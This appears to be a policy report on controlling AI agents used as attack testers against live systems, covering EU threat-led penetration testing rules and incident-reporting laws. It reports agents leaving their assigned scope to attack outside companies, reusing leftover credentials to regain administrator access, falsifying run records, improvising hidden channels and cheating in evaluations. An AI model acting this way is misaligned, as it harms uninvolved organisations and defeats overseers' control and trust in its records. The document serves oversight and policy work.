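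Tests that reach another organisation also belong in this group, and they need that organisation's permission as well as the company's own approval. In November 2026, a Railway engineer admitted testing AI agents on Primcloud, a rival platform. Primcloud's founder said the agents had looked for customer secrets and scanned its network, although no data was lost (Waqas, 2026, *Railway Engineer Admits Running AI Agents Against Rival Cloud Platform*). Approval from a Railway manager could have covered only the risk to Railway, so the test would still have needed Primcloud's permission.

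The insurer should assign these tiers by what the test can reach, not by the name of the environment. SaaStr thought it was working on a preview, and PocketOS's agent had a task in staging, so both companies might have chosen the lightest tier if they had gone by name. Before each launch, an automated check on the test machine could try to log in to the production systems with every credential stored on that machine, and block the test if any of them works.

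## Attack tests on live bank systems, and AI agents as testers

The insurer could answer its question with a read-only copy of its data. An organisation that wants to know whether it could withstand a determined attacker may have to let someone attack its production systems. Large banks in the European Union already allow such attacks, under rules that cover most of the steps of change control.

EU law calls the exercise threat-led penetration testing. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system, and it is threat-led if the testers copy the methods of the attackers most likely to target that bank. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), adopted in December 2022, makes these tests compulsory for selected firms. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) adds detailed technical standards. The standards follow TIBER-EU, a testing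 framework that the European Central Bank (ECB) first published in May 2018 (ECB guide for significant banks, 2025). The current version, the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), is also a handbook for complying with DORA.

Article 26 of DORA (official text on EUR-Lex) requires an attack test at least every three years, though a supervisor can change the frequency. By default, this applies to systemically important banks, the largest payment companies and insurers, and market infrastructure such as central counterparties, which guarantee trades between other firms. Most other financial firms need only the lighter tests in Articles 24 and 25, according to *DORA*, a guide from Austria's financial regulator, the FMA.

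### Why the tests use production systems

A conventional penetration test often examines one system in isolation. The European Commission wanted tests to cover an attack on the whole firm, including its staff and procedures. A copy of a payment system is a poor substitute for the live one, because it has no security staff watching it at night and no helpdesk that a caller could persuade to reset a password.

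The staff who defend the bank do not know about the test, since they would be more alert than usual if they expected an attack. The exercise can show whether anyone notices an intruder and how well they respond. AISI could not measure this on its simplified cyber ranges, which had no active defenders.

Attacking live systems can crash them, interrupt services, or cause data to be lost, altered or disclosed. Under the ECB's framework, the bank is responsible for these risks even though an outside company usually carries out the attack and a public authority oversees it.

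### The control team

A small control team inside the bank manages the test. Its members need seniority, deep knowledge of the bank and access to the management board. One of them, the control team lead, runs the test day to day. The attackers are called the red team, and the defenders, who don't know about the test, are called the blue team.

The public authority assigns a test manager and at least one alternate, who check that the test follows the rules but do not run it. The European Commission encourages authorities not to let these people supervise the same bank during the test, partly because it is meant for learning.

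The control team is especially important when the blue team detects the attack. Staff who believe the attack is real might call the police or disconnect a payment system. The ECB therefore wants trusted members of the control team at the top of the incident escalation chain, where they can contain the response without revealing the test.

In June 2026, OpenAI's responders knew that a test had caused an alert, but they let the test continue even though its agents had left their assigned target. A control team has an approved plan and a log of the testers' actions, so it can check whether activity belongs to the test and whether the plan allows it.

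### Risk, scope and suppliers

Before the attack, the control team assesses at least six types of risk, including giving outsiders access to sensitive information, failing to restore every system afterwards, and damage the blue team might do while fighting the attack. A review of only the testers' actions would not cover that last risk. The team must also consider effects on other firms and on financial stability, and keep reviewing them during the test. The ECB also expects the bank to make sure before any testing that it can back up and restore the systems in scope.

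The bank writes a scope document that lists its critical functions, the systems behind them and the flags, which are the testers' objectives. One flag might be the ability to alter a payment record. Both the bank's management body and the authority must approve the document.

Under the ECB's framework, testers may pass through the bank's entire IT infrastructure to reach specific flags, as a real attacker would. They may not add systems to the scope without permission, so they need to know which infrastructure belongs to the bank and which belongs to somebody else.

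That boundary is hard to draw because banks depend on outside suppliers. If a supplier's systems are in scope, DORA requires the bank to ensure that the supplier takes part, and the bank remains responsible for compliance. The ECB recommends contracts that allow such testing. If a test could harm the supplier's customers outside the financial sector, several banks can arrange a pooled test, in which the supplier hires the tester and one bank directs the work. By contrast, none of the outside companies that OpenAI's agents reached had agreed to take part in a test.

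### Who may attack the bank

An external red team needs a manager with at least five years' experience and two more testers with at least two years each. It must supply five references from earlier work and carry insurance that covers misconduct and negligence. If no qualified team is available, a bank may use a less experienced one but must take measures against the added risk and record them.

The standards forbid testers from destroying equipment without authorisation, making uncontrolled changes to data or systems, or deliberately interrupting critical functions. The ECB also suggests that contracts prohibit blackmail and bribing or threatening employees. The test plan must list the techniques testers may and may not use, and the ethical limits on deceiving staff.

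Significant banks must use external testers. Other firms may use their own staff if the authority approves, but every third test must involve external testers. The ECB warns that internal testers know which attacks the bank can detect, so their tests may be less realistic.

### The phases

The table combines the deadlines in the standards with the ECB's typical durations.

| Phase | What happens | Time |
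|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The authority notifies the bank, which submits a project plan within three months, settles the scope and hires the testers | Up to 6 months |
| Threat intelligence | An outside firm studies the likely attackers and what they could learn about the bank. The control team lead chooses at least three scenarios | About 4 to 6 weeks |
| Attack plan | The testers turn the scenarios into a detailed plan, which the control team and the authority approve | About 2 to 3 weeks |
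| Active attack | The testers try to reach the flags | At least 12 weeks |
| Reports and replay | The red team reports within 4 weeks. The blue team then writes its own report, and the two teams replay the attack | Up to 10 weeks |
| Findings and repairs | The bank submits a summary of the findings and a plan for fixing them | Up to 8 weeks after the authority confirms that both reports are complete |

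If the bank uses all the time allowed, a test with a 12-week attack takes about 62 to 65 weeks, plus the time the authority needs for its approvals. The attack takes up less than a fifth of that time.

During the attack, the testers report to the control team and the test manager at least once a week. If they get stuck, the control team may give them a leg-up, such as a login or information about the internal network. The test plan describes the likely leg-ups and sets deadlines for providing them. Leg-ups let the bank test its inner defences even if its outer ones hold, and they give the testers an approved way to continue when their first approach fails.

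### Stopping, restoring and reviewing

The control team lead may suspend the test if exceptional circumstances threaten data, systems or services at the bank, its suppliers or other financial firms. The standards do not require the authority's permission for this. The ECB's framework lets the control team halt the test at any time because of possible damage, although under another passage the lead should consult the test manager before suspending it.

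After a serious problem, a test can sometimes continue only if the red and blue teams work together openly. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) treats this as a last resort, and the test manager must agree to it first.

After the attack, the testers remove their malware, disable the channels they used to control it, and securely delete any passwords and keys they obtained. They also tell the bank which accounts they compromised. The standards include "scope and date kill switches" in the clean-up without defining them. These presumably stop the testers' tools from working outside the agreed systems or after an agreed date. The testers must also plan for backups made during the test, because restoring one later could bring back their malware.

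The ECB would ideally delay this restoration until the red and blue teams have replayed the attack together. That could leave the testers' tools in place for up to ten weeks, which would help the defenders study them but also give a real attacker time to find them. The delay would be especially risky with AI agents. On 19 July, agents at OpenAI regained administrator access with keys and code that earlier agents had left behind.

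In the replay, the two teams compare each attack step with what the defenders saw and did. They then try other attacks together in an exercise called purple teaming, which TIBER-EU made mandatory in its 2025 update, according to the ECB. For every weakness, the repair plan must give the root cause, the proposed fix and the staff responsible. The test has no pass or fail result, and the authority attests only that the bank carried it out according to the rules.

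### What carries over to AI agents

Much of this would also work for a test in which AI agents attack a live system. The organisation can still appoint a control team, check its backups, define flags, get its suppliers' consent and log every action.

Leg-ups could be particularly useful with AI agents. In several of the 2026 incidents, agents went after outside systems when their assigned task had stalled. An agent that can ask for help has less reason to do this, and the control team can either provide the help or end the run. But an agent may not ask, so the organisation still needs a technical boundary.

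The requirements for testers are harder to adapt to AI agents. References are useful because a person's past conduct is some guide to their future conduct. A new model version can behave very differently from the last one, so the equivalent evidence for an agent would be test results for the exact version, prompt and tools. Insurance can cover the company that runs the agent, but the bank should ask whether the policy covers a harmful action that no person chose.

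A bank can phone a human tester and ask them to stop, but an AI agent may misinterpret such a message or carry on, as Claude Mythos 5 sometimes did after reminders about its scope. The control team therefore needs to be able to end the run and cut off the agent's access without its cooperation.

Weekly reports are also far too slow. The attack on Hugging Face's production systems lasted less than three days, so a weekly report could have come after it ended. Even the daily meetings the ECB recommends could come too late, so an agent needs a live monitor.

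Letting an agent pass through the bank's entire infrastructure would be risky too. A human tester who finds a server whose owner they don't recognize can ask about it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company even after identifying it as real, partly because the company's name matched its target's. For an agent, the bank should turn the test's scope into a list of permitted addresses and have a network gateway block everything else.

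The EU standards do not mention AI agents. They require a red team of at least three experienced people. A bank could probably let those people use an agent as a tool if the approved plan covered it, but it could not replace them with an agent. The exemption for less qualified testers is meant for cases where suitable providers are unavailable.

Tests by agents that a significant bank ran itself would probably count as internal and so could not satisfy the three-yearly requirement. The bank could still use the agents in its ordinary testing programme. DORA requires appropriate tests at least once a year on every system that supports a critical function, and those tests may be internal if the testers are independent and the bank avoids conflicts of interest.

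### The case for continuous attacks

In its August report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI urges organisations to go much further and continuously run their own red-team agents against production, which it calls vital. The agents would check that the most important security rules, which the report calls invariants, still hold. One such rule might be that no office laptop can ever reach the customer payments database.

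The argument starts from how often production systems change. A single mistake can open a gap, and so can several unrelated changes over days or weeks, each of which looked harmless to the person who made it. An invariant that held during the last test may no longer hold. OpenAI expects attackers to use groups of agents that find such gaps quickly, share what they learn, and combine small weaknesses that reviewers assessed one at a time.

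Frequent tests can greatly shorten the time a gap stays open. If a gap appears at a random moment and the next test is certain to find it, the average wait is 18 months for a bank that tests every three years and 12 hours for one that tests every night. Even if each nightly test had only an independent 20 per cent chance of finding the gap, there would be an 89 per cent chance of finding it within ten nights.

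Nightly runs would not be fully independent, because an agent may miss the same gap for the same reason each time. Occasionally changing the model, the starting point or the instructions would help.

AISI's December test and the attack on Hugging Face are good evidence that agents can find serious weaknesses, but neither shows that agents can attack a system in daily use without harming it. The December test used a simulated network, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face left the company with an emergency.

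The advice also went beyond OpenAI's own practice. In August, OpenAI was doing initial assessments through its existing security and red-team processes, and was still working towards continuous testing by agents. Its plan covered research environments rather than customer-facing products, and included no results from continuous attacks on production systems. OpenAI also sells models that could do this testing. Its argument about how fast defences decay is sound, but it has not published a safety record to support its recommendation.

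### The added risk

An agent that works every night takes far more actions than a human team that works for 12 weeks every three years. Suppose that one action in a million disrupts a service. Three people who each take 200 actions a day for 60 working days take 36,000 actions, so the chance of at least one disruption is about 3.5 per cent. Twenty agents that each take 500 actions a night take 3.65 million a year. The chance of at least one disruption in that year is about 97 per cent, and the average number of disruptions is between three and four.

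The organisation could reduce this risk by running fewer agents or limiting what they can do. But it should not assume that a test is safe because it has run a hundred times without trouble. In this example, a hundred nights would pass without a disruption 37 per cent of the time.

Regular test attacks could also make the defenders worse at their job. If most alarms come from the organisation's own agents, staff may assume the next one does too, and a real attacker could hide among the test traffic. The blue team in a bank test does not have this problem, because it assumes every attack is real.

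The agents' findings are dangerous because a year of results might include working routes into the most important systems, along with any passwords found on the way. The EU standards require testers to delete such credentials securely at the end of a test. A continuous test has no end, so the organisation would have to delete them securely after every run.

Agents that work together may find more weaknesses, but they are also harder to control. OpenAI believes that training its models to use an official collaboration tool led them to improvise other channels when the tool was not available. The organisation therefore has to remove or monitor any shared storage that agents could use to leave messages, even if it provides an official channel.

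### Limits that would make it a controlled change

The safest way to start is for the owner to give the agent one invariant to test, rather than telling it to find any way to cause harm. The owner can also plant a harmless flag, such as a fictional customer in the payments database. If the agent reads that record, it has proved that the invariant can be broken. The harness can then end the run, and the agent has had no reason to open a real customer's file.

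The agent can start with an ordinary employee's access, much as the control team gives human testers a leg-up. It then tests what an intruder could do with one stolen password. Because it does not have to steal the password, it needs neither the open internet nor permission to deceive staff. Human testers can keep the task of stealing passwords, which involves difficult judgments about how far to go with a real person.

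Fixed rules should control what the agent can do from there. A gateway could allow connections only to listed systems and block changes to those systems unless a member of the control team approves. A supplier's systems should stay off the list until the supplier has agreed. If the agent finds a password, it should report the location and not use the password until someone approves. The coding agent at PocketOS caused its damage by using a credential it had found.

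A second model can also check an agent's commands before they run. OpenAI's coding product does this in its "auto-review" mode for commands that need elevated permissions. In preliminary experiments on records of the July attack, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. Because such a reviewer can miss some dangerous actions, it should supplement a fixed rule rather than replace it.

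The security staff can know about most of these tests, because a rule that blocks laptops from the payments database works the same way whether or not anyone expects the attempt. They can check each alarm against a live log of the agents' actions. If an alarm does not match the log, they should suspend all the agents and treat the activity as a real attack. Tests of whether staff would notice an intruder still need secrecy, but the organisation can run those less often, with human testers and a control team.

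The first runs should use one agent at low speed during working hours, with a member of the control team watching. If those go well, the owner can give the configuration a standing approval on the same terms as a repeated company benchmark. That approval should also lapse if the agent gains access to a new system.

Organisations can also test continuously without constantly attacking production. DORA already requires central counterparties and central securities depositories, which hold records of who owns securities, to assess vulnerabilities before they deploy or redeploy software that supports a critical function. Other organisations could copy this by running their agents on a replica before each significant change, then repeating a few checks on the live system afterwards. They could also run the agents on production weekly to look for gaps that no single change had caused. The agents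 would then do most of their work on the replica, where a mistake cannot interrupt payments.

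## Whether reporting laws cover harm done during a test

When testers attack a European bank, a public authority monitors the test from planning to the final report. No authority monitored OpenAI's tests in July 2026, and the public learned about the breach because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. Lawmakers have begun to require reports of serious AI incidents, but their rules often treat tests differently from ordinary use.

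### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach. The bill would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. It would apply to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

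The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would have 90 days to write the detailed rules. Companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), also lists throttling, which means slowing a model or limiting its computing power. The bill would only make DHS consider requiring throttling and several other milder measures.

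The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take any of these steps, but only after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a "covered incident" had already occurred. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, and DHS would check that it had complied. An appeal would not suspend the order, and a company that defied it could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

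Companies would also have to report every covered incident to DHS within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The bill lists four kinds of incident, and each counts only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The same definition governs shutdown orders, so the exemption would limit both DHS's right to be told about an incident and its power to stop a model.

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants the House to pass it before the current Congress ends in early January. If Congress does not pass it by then, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it, though Democrats will by then have the House majority and Lieu will hold their fourth-highest post there.

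### The OpenAI incident under the bill

The bill defines red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment", and a lawyer could argue that OpenAI's environment stopped being controlled once the agents got out. That argument does not apply to "other structured testing", which the bill leaves undefined. OpenAI's tests were clearly structured, with set tasks and an automated score.

The result then depends on what "outside" means. If it refers to the activity that led to the harm, OpenAI would not have had to report the attack on Hugging Face, because the attack was part of a test. If it refers to where the harm occurred, the exemption would not apply, because Hugging Face's servers were outside the test. The first reading is more natural, and a company that preferred not to report would choose it.

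The table shows how the breach would fare if the exemption did not apply.

| Covered incident | Would the July breach qualify? |
|---|---|
| The model sabotages or interferes with a lawful shutdown instruction | Probably not. Responders ended the runs without any reported resistance |
| Unintended conduct kills at least ten people or does $100 million in economic damage | No. Nobody died, and nobody has reported damage on that scale |
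| The model conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | Arguably. METR found that agents had falsified parts of some run records, but OpenAI reports that the logs its monitors ultimately received were intact |
| Loss of control, in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend | Probably. The agents attacked a company that had nothing to do with their task |

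The exemption therefore probably removes the duty to report harm done during a test. It covers all four kinds of incident, so on the natural reading a company would not have to report even a test that killed ten people.

The bill may also not apply because most of the July activity came from a model that OpenAI had not released. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill as covering only systems that a company offers to others, but the text is less clear. Once a company qualifies through one product, its duties concern "a covered technology of such covered entity", which might include an expensive model that only its own staff use. DHS could settle this point, because the bill lets it update the definitions of covered companies and covered technology. It could not change the definition of a covered incident, so only Congress could narrow the testing exemption.

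Even without the exemption, the bill would have done little for Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI connected its tests to the attack, so its report would have been due 15 days later, on 4 August, two weeks after its public disclosure. If the 15 days had started with the security alert of 27 June, the report would have been due on 12 July, when agents were already inside Hugging Face's systems. The bill also does not require anyone to warn the victims of an incident, and it would shield companies' nonpublic submissions from public-records requests.

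The sponsors probably did not have the OpenAI incident in mind when they wrote the exemption, although they presented the bill as an answer to it. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

### State laws and the European code

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will follow on 1 January 2027. Both require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how companies can comply.

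| Rules | Wording on tests | Time allowed for a report |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Every kind of incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Deception by a model counts only "outside the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Almost the same as California's | 72 hours |
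| EU AI Act and code of practice | The Act excludes "research, testing or development activity" before a model is on the market | Under the code, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |

The state exemption is much narrower than the one in the federal bill. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that California, New York and Illinois define these incidents identically. Three of the four categories require actual harm, such as an injury after a loss of control, and have no exception for tests. The fourth, the only one that mentions evaluations, covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.

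KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats the exemption as covering the kind of evaluation OpenAI ran. Arnold and Llerena read the exemption more narrowly, and their reading fits its wording better because OpenAI designed the test to elicit attacks on assigned software, which did not require deceiving OpenAI.

Arnold and Llerena still doubted that the law required a report. In July it was unclear whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR later found falsified records, which makes deception easier to argue. But the incident must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the law limits that term to risks on the scale of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They thought this would be the hardest condition to meet, since the breach injured nobody and did limited financial harm.

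California's officials agreed that no report was required. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The same month, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

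A report under SB 53 might not have added much. The law calls for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. OpenAI's voluntary technical report contained far more, but a company can decline to write a voluntary report.

The European rules are harder to apply. The code covers a model's whole life cycle and has no clause like California's, but it is voluntary and cannot widen the Act it explains. The Act's exclusion for testing before release probably covers the research model. The exclusion does not apply to tests "in real world conditions", but that phrase describes planned trials better than an unintended escape. European regulators would have a stronger case for requiring a report about GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI had already released it.

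Congress could also replace the state rules. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill, would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, has since outlined a version that would keep more protective state laws. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Suhas Subramanyam, another Democrat, wants to add language on containing models because of the Hugging Face incident.

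### Why lawmakers exempt tests

Testers try to provoke bad behaviour so that developers can fix it before release. In July, AISI reported that all five models it had examined tried to cheat in its cyber evaluations, at rates between 8 and 14 per cent. If every attempt counted as a loss of control, an evaluation with 5,000 runs and a 10 per cent rate would produce 500 reports. Anthropic's simulated replays of its own incidents would have added 123 more for Claude Mythos 5 alone, none of which involved a victim. An agency that received thousands of such reports could easily overlook a serious one.

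Companies might also test less. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a risk assessment can trigger a reporting duty, and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, a company has a reason to skip it or do it badly. A developer that searched thoroughly for dangerous behaviour would have more to report than one that barely looked.

These are good reasons to exempt a model's behaviour towards simulated targets, but not harm to outsiders, because a break-in at another company is not a test result. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, describes the breach as the first publicly verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved organisation's systems from start to finish. Because testers run the strongest models without their safeguards, a blanket exemption would leave governments least informed about the models most able to do this kind of damage.

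### A narrower exemption

A law could require a report on anything that leaves a test and exempt the rest. Permission is a better dividing line than the network boundary, because AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access. The law could require a report whenever a model under test gained access to an outsider's system, used an outsider's credentials, changed or copied private data, or deceived someone who had not agreed to take part.

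This rule would cover the attack on Hugging Face, all four of Anthropic's incidents, and the fake identities that Mythos 5 created in AISI's test. It would leave out the 2024 episode in which o1-preview found a way into the machine hosting its test, since no outsider was involved. Just opening a public web page would not count either. Without that limit, companies might have to report huge numbers of harmless connections. Anthropic's search for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts.

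Google learned about its models' break-ins at the end of July. Under the rule's 15-day limit, a government would also have known about them by mid-August, about a month before Google confirmed the case.

The rule would need to cover training too. In late May, OpenAI's agents set up a relay on Hugging Face during training, and an internal team noticed around the same time that agents were reaching the internet without permission. If the team had recognised this as misuse of another company's service, a report would have been due by about 10 June, a month before the breach. Even if a government office had done nothing with the report, somebody at OpenAI would have had to write down what the agents had done, and the people who restarted the tests in July could have seen that record.

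If a reporting deadline runs from when a company becomes aware of an incident, the company can meet it long after the incident happened. Anthropic found one of its break-ins about seven months late, and would still have met a 15-day deadline by reporting promptly after that. A company that never searched its records would have nothing to report. The law should therefore also require companies to keep records of high-risk tests and search them within a set time. It should require them to tell victims directly too, since the first two organisations Anthropic contacted had noticed nothing.

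OpenAI's loss of control over part of its own research infrastructure on 19 July is a harder case, because a rule that covers only harm to outsiders would exempt it. Arnold and Llerena argue that loss of control should be reportable even without harm. They also suggest periodic reports for less urgent matters, and letting companies combine and anonymise some of what they submit. Companies could report serious internal failures in a confidential summary every few months, but would have to report harm to an outsider promptly and give a fuller account later.

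### Who investigates

A developer's own report cannot establish why a model misbehaved. On 28 July, METR published a proposal for outside investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, companies would log all such incidents and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least closely reviewing the work. METR had documented 44 incidents at major developers in a report that May.

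The investigators would establish which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed and whether they colluded or deceived anyone. They would then look for the cause in training, and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would address it. They would need to run the models themselves, interview staff, read complete transcripts and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR would also like them to test whether the behaviour changes when parts of the training data are removed. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so a narrower one could establish the basic facts first.

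METR's own investigation at OpenAI a few weeks later fell well short of this because its researchers could not run experiments on the main research model. A company that invites investigators can set such limits. The Kill Switch Act would let DHS demand documents and testimony, but the testing exemption would make that power hard to use for an incident like this one.

Other agencies can investigate under existing law. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the OpenAI hack. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an inquiry begun that summer. It reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month, Axios reported in *The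 FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency also wanted testimony from Anthropic's executives.

The FTC is relying on its general power over unfair or deceptive practices, so it does not need to show that an event was a "critical safety incident" or happened outside a test. Its inquiry may reveal more than a state incident report would. But consumer protection law addresses only indirectly whether a developer contained its tests properly, and the FTC can keep much of what it collects confidential.

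The law is less settled on whether a developer is liable for unauthorised access by its model. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, told KQED that if a foreign state had deliberately carried out the same intrusion, it would probably be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. His answer does not directly apply to OpenAI, because the Act's central offences require intent and OpenAI had not meant its agents to attack anyone outside the test.
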